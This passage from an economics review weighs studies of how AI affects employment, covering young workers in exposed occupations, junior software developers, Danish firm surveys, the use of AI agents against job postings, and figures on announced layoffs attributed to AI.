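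They partly concede the point about timing. When they compare workers within the same firm, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. In Sweden, the central bank raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers writing in ProMarket used that gap to separate the effects of the two events on job adverts on the public employment service's website, and reported little evidence that ChatGPT caused the decline.

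Adjusting for education changes the estimate more than adjusting for interest rates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the 18-point fall halves to 9. The pandemic may have left recent graduates with weaker skills, in which case the smaller figure is more accurate. Or AI may be best at the things formal education teaches, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. More and less exposed occupations barely overlap in their shares of graduates, since no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent.

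Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points at ADP's clients but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the margin of error includes zero. In professional, information and financial services the two sources are similar, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. The sources differ for education, health care and public administration, where the government survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. Part of the difference between the sources comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. The gap is therefore well supported for the industries that employ most analysts, lawyers and programmers, but not for the whole economy.

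Young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to other jobs by mid-2020, because office staff could work from home during the pandemic. It has since fallen about 30 points. A return to normal could explain about 13 of those points, but not the other 17, which took exposed jobs below their relative position in 2018 and 2019.

### Software developers

The first version of the ADP study, published in August 2025, reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older developers held up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later attributed the fall to "various factors", not to AI alone.

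Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and borrowing became more expensive in 2022. An American tax change that took effect the same year required firms to deduct the cost of developing software over at least five years instead of all at once. A start-up that had $1 million in revenue and spent all of it on American developers could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 although it had made no profit. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States. Vacancies for software engineers began to recover at about the same time. The timing fits the tax explanation, but the recovery could also reflect stronger demand for software.

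These causes are specific to technology, but the wider gap for young workers remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations or technology firms. So the slump in software hiring does not explain the gap, and the case for an AI effect does not depend on data about developers.

After ChatGPT appeared, pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than pay for older developers, though the difference has narrowed. Falling demand for juniors would normally slow their pay growth. Their pay may have grown faster because firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid juniors, which would raise the average, or because fewer young people wanted the jobs.

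Employment has fallen among junior developers but held steady among experienced ones, as partial automation would produce if AI wrote code and senior staff checked it. This pattern doesn't show whether demand for software has grown enough to maintain total employment in the profession. The output data described earlier showed many more lines of code but only about 30 per cent more releases, and no study has yet matched those figures to the number of developers at the same firms.

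### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with Statistics Denmark to survey 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and find out which employers were using AI. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of jobs, hours and pay up to December 2024, then compared workers and workplaces that had taken up chatbots with similar ones that had not.

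Young people's employment in exposed occupations has also fallen in Denmark, but the firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the fall. Workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots hired and lost people at about the same rates as other workplaces, including among the youngest workers. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out an average effect of more than 2 per cent on chatbot users' earnings or hours. Of the users, 85 per cent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. In terms of the headcount identity, firms got more or different work from the same people.

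Chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, and the earnings of users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed Danes' earnings. But there were too few of them to affect the average.

A comparison of firms that adopted AI with firms that did not would miss the effect on junior hiring if both groups stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon. The records also end before AI agents became common. Bonin and colleagues, whose Danish data run a year longer, found employment at early adopters about 11 per cent below trend. The effect may have begun in 2025, or the results may differ because one study relied on workers' reports and the other on firms' answers to an official survey.

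Estimates of how many American firms use AI vary widely. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, cites a Census Bureau survey that put the share near 10 per cent and Ramp subscription data that put it at 44 per cent. He suggests that an AI company could offer discounts to randomly chosen firms and then track their hiring to measure the effect of adoption. No employment study has yet reported such an experiment.

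Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied American firms that build their own AI. They used résumés to identify each firm's AI specialists between 2010 and 2023 and the applications those specialists had built, then matched the applications to the tasks of each occupation. Successful firms adopt more AI, so to separate out AI's own effect, the researchers used the universities from which each firm had long recruited. When those universities began to produce more AI graduates, the firm could adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons unrelated to its own prospects.

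A one-standard-deviation increase in the overlap between a firm's AI and an occupation's tasks reduced that occupation's share of the firm's staff by about 14.5 per cent over five years. When the overlap was concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5 per cent, because workers could put more effort into their other tasks. Firms that adopted AI also increased their sales, profits and total staff. That growth offset most of the loss, since exposed jobs are more common at the firms that grew. Even so, business, financial and engineering occupations lost nearly 2 per cent of their share of employment over five years.

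This is the clearest evidence that growth can offset displacement, but it covers machine learning from before chatbots. It also can't show that total demand rose, because adopters may have taken some of their growth from rivals, as they did among French manufacturers.

### AI agents and job postings

AI agents carry out several steps of a task on their own, so they could replace more of a job than a chatbot does. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, November 2026) was the first study of agents' effect across many companies.

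Researchers measured the use of AI agents with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2 per cent of the world's AI use. They counted a response as an agent's work if it ended with the model calling an outside tool, such as a database. These responses rose from 8.5 per cent of the text processed in September 2025 to 76.8 per cent a year later.

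Borri and colleagues then inferred each listed company's exposure from its share price. A company has high exposure if its shares tended to rise, relative to the market, in weeks when the use of agents grew quickly. They matched 1,784 companies to 34.8 million job postings. At companies with exposure one standard deviation higher, postings grew 2.1 per cent less over the next six months and 3.2 per cent less over nine.

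Anthropic's release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025 made agents much more capable. Before the release, exposure had no detectable relationship with postings. Over the six months after it, growth in postings was 4.7 per cent lower for each standard deviation of exposure. The difference was significant for non-senior jobs and for jobs requiring less than six years' experience, but not for senior jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet had found that junior and senior postings fell in parallel up to August 2025, so agents may have had a different effect from chatbots.

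If hires fell in line with postings, the effect on headcount so far would be small. A firm with 1,000 staff that normally fills 100 posts a year would hire two or three fewer people in six months. The shortfall would grow if the decline in hiring lasted.

The weak point is the measure of exposure. Each exposure score uses only 26 weeks of share prices, which move for many reasons. Companies with higher scores were more likely to mention AI agents in later filings, but only by 1.4 percentage points for each standard deviation. The largest estimated effect by industry was in health care, where it would be surprising for agents to reduce hiring first. Anything else that affected the same companies from October 2025 would also look like an effect of agents.

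### Which studies could detect extra demand

Comparing junior staff with their colleagues mostly measures displacement. Suppose a firm has 50 juniors in jobs exposed to AI and 50 other staff. AI lets the firm cut prices and win business, and it ends up with 45 juniors and 60 others. Its headcount has grown by 5 per cent, but junior employment has fallen by 25 per cent relative to that of other staff (0.9 ÷ 1.2 = 0.75). A study that removes the firm's overall growth would record only the 25 per cent relative fall.

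| Study | Extra demand it could detect | Extra demand it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, exposed jobs against others | More work for people in exposed jobs at the same firms | Growth in other occupations, which makes the gap look worse, and most new firms |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, within firms | More work for exposed staff than for their colleagues | All growth that the whole firm shares |
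| Iscenko and Curto Millet | None separately, since the test is about timing | Any growth that does not show up in job postings |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Growth at workplaces that adopted chatbots, up to December 2024 | Growth that reaches adopters and non-adopters alike, and anything later |
| Hampole and colleagues | Growth of firms that adopted AI, over five years | Whether that growth came from rivals |
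| Borri and colleagues | Any extra demand that leads a listed company to advertise jobs within nine months | Slower growth, and growth at unlisted and new firms |

Of the six studies, only the one by Hampole and colleagues follows adopters' sales and staff for long enough to show any demand response. None of the six records both prices and sales volumes, so none can estimate the price elasticity of demand.

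### Why losses can appear before gains

Employment data will tend to show displacement first, even if demand eventually makes up for the lost jobs. A firm can cancel a vacancy on the day it starts using new software, but lower prices may have to wait until contracts come up for renewal, new products have to be developed and sold, and new firms need customers before they can pay staff.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, looked for this sequence in the spread of computers. Firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later accounted for 42 per cent of American payroll jobs by 1998. Between 1982 and 1998, new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms cut a net total of about a million a year. Part of that contrast arises because a firm in its first year can only add jobs. The five-year figures are more useful, as each year's new firms together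 still had about 80 per cent of their original employment by then.

To connect the sequence with automation, they scored 84 industries by how closely 1980s automation patents matched the work people did there. The table gives the difference in employment associated with a score one standard deviation higher, in percentage points of the industry's 1978 employment. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

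| | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms operating before 1977 | −4.95 (standard error 1.84) | −9.39 (standard error 6.57) |
| Firms that started in 1977 or later | +0.82 (standard error 1.28) | +5.94 (standard error 7.17) |

Only the early loss at existing firms is clearly different from zero. Taken at face value, the 1998 estimates mean that new firms had replaced about 63 per cent of the lost jobs after two decades. But the range for existing firms runs from a loss of about 22 points to a gain of about 4, and the range for new firms from a loss of about 8 to a gain of about 20, so the data are consistent with new firms replacing all of the lost jobs or none of them. Esposito and Zhang call the later evidence suggestive.

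In their model, the effect of AI on paid hours depends on how quickly firms adopt it. If AI makes firms more efficient overnight, paid hours fall by 4.6 per cent at once. If the same gain spreads over seven years, which is how they describe AI adoption so far, hours dip by only a quarter of a per cent and recover after about seven years. The dip occurs because the model assumes that existing products take time to expand. If they could expand immediately, total hours would not fall.

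American records of jobs gained and lost up to the first quarter of 2026 show no relationship between an industry's exposure to language models and either job losses at existing firms or hiring by new ones. Esposito and Zhang's model predicts a dip of a quarter of a per cent, which is too small to find in these records, but they acknowledge that the records would look the same if AI had no effect. Other researchers have found 10 to 20 per cent more new businesses in industries where AI can help with starting one. Those figures count applications and registrations, so they can include founders who work alone with AI and employ nobody.

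The timing argument is a good reason not to treat early losses as the final result, but it isn't evidence that the jobs will come back. A fall in junior hiring looks the same at first whether hiring recovers in two years or never does. In Fofanah's simulated labour market, AI also took some of the new positions that growth created.

### Layoff counts and employer surveys

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. As of September 2026, employers had cited AI for 21 per cent of announced cuts, up from about 5 per cent in 2025. The increase may mean that AI is causing a larger share of cuts or that employers have become more willing to cite it.

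Even taken at face value, the number of announced job cuts attributed to AI is small compared with ordinary layoffs. Employers announced about 1.2 million cuts in 2025. If 21 per cent of that number were attributed to AI, the total would be about 250,000 a year, while American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Some announced cuts take years or never happen. The count also excludes jobs left unfilled, which account for most of the change found in the payroll studies.

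De Lima, Johnston and Malin report that in S&P Global's survey, more firms said AI had reduced their workforce over the past year than said it had increased it, a balance of −5 points. For the coming year, the expected balance is −13 points among large firms, +2 among medium-sized firms and +3 among small firms. These balances count firms rather than jobs, so a firm that cuts 5,000 jobs and a firm that adds one cancel out.

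De Lima and colleagues also examined headcount at the 1,200 large companies in a global share index. Between January 2025 and January 2026 it fell at 994 of them and rose at 153. The large firms in the survey reported a balance of only −8 points for AI's effect on headcount over the past year, so most of the decline probably had other causes. Among companies with AI projects, 24 per cent listed cutting headcount as an aim, and 64 per cent listed more efficient processes.

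Employers' accounts of AI's role are as unreliable here as in the bank announcements. The Brookings review notes that a chief executive can blame AI for layoffs "more proudly" than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Other employers play down AI's role, so assuming that all the figures are too high would not correct them.

Unemployment claims record job losses regardless of what employers say about AI. Researchers at the California Policy Lab used them to track layoffs in California. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.
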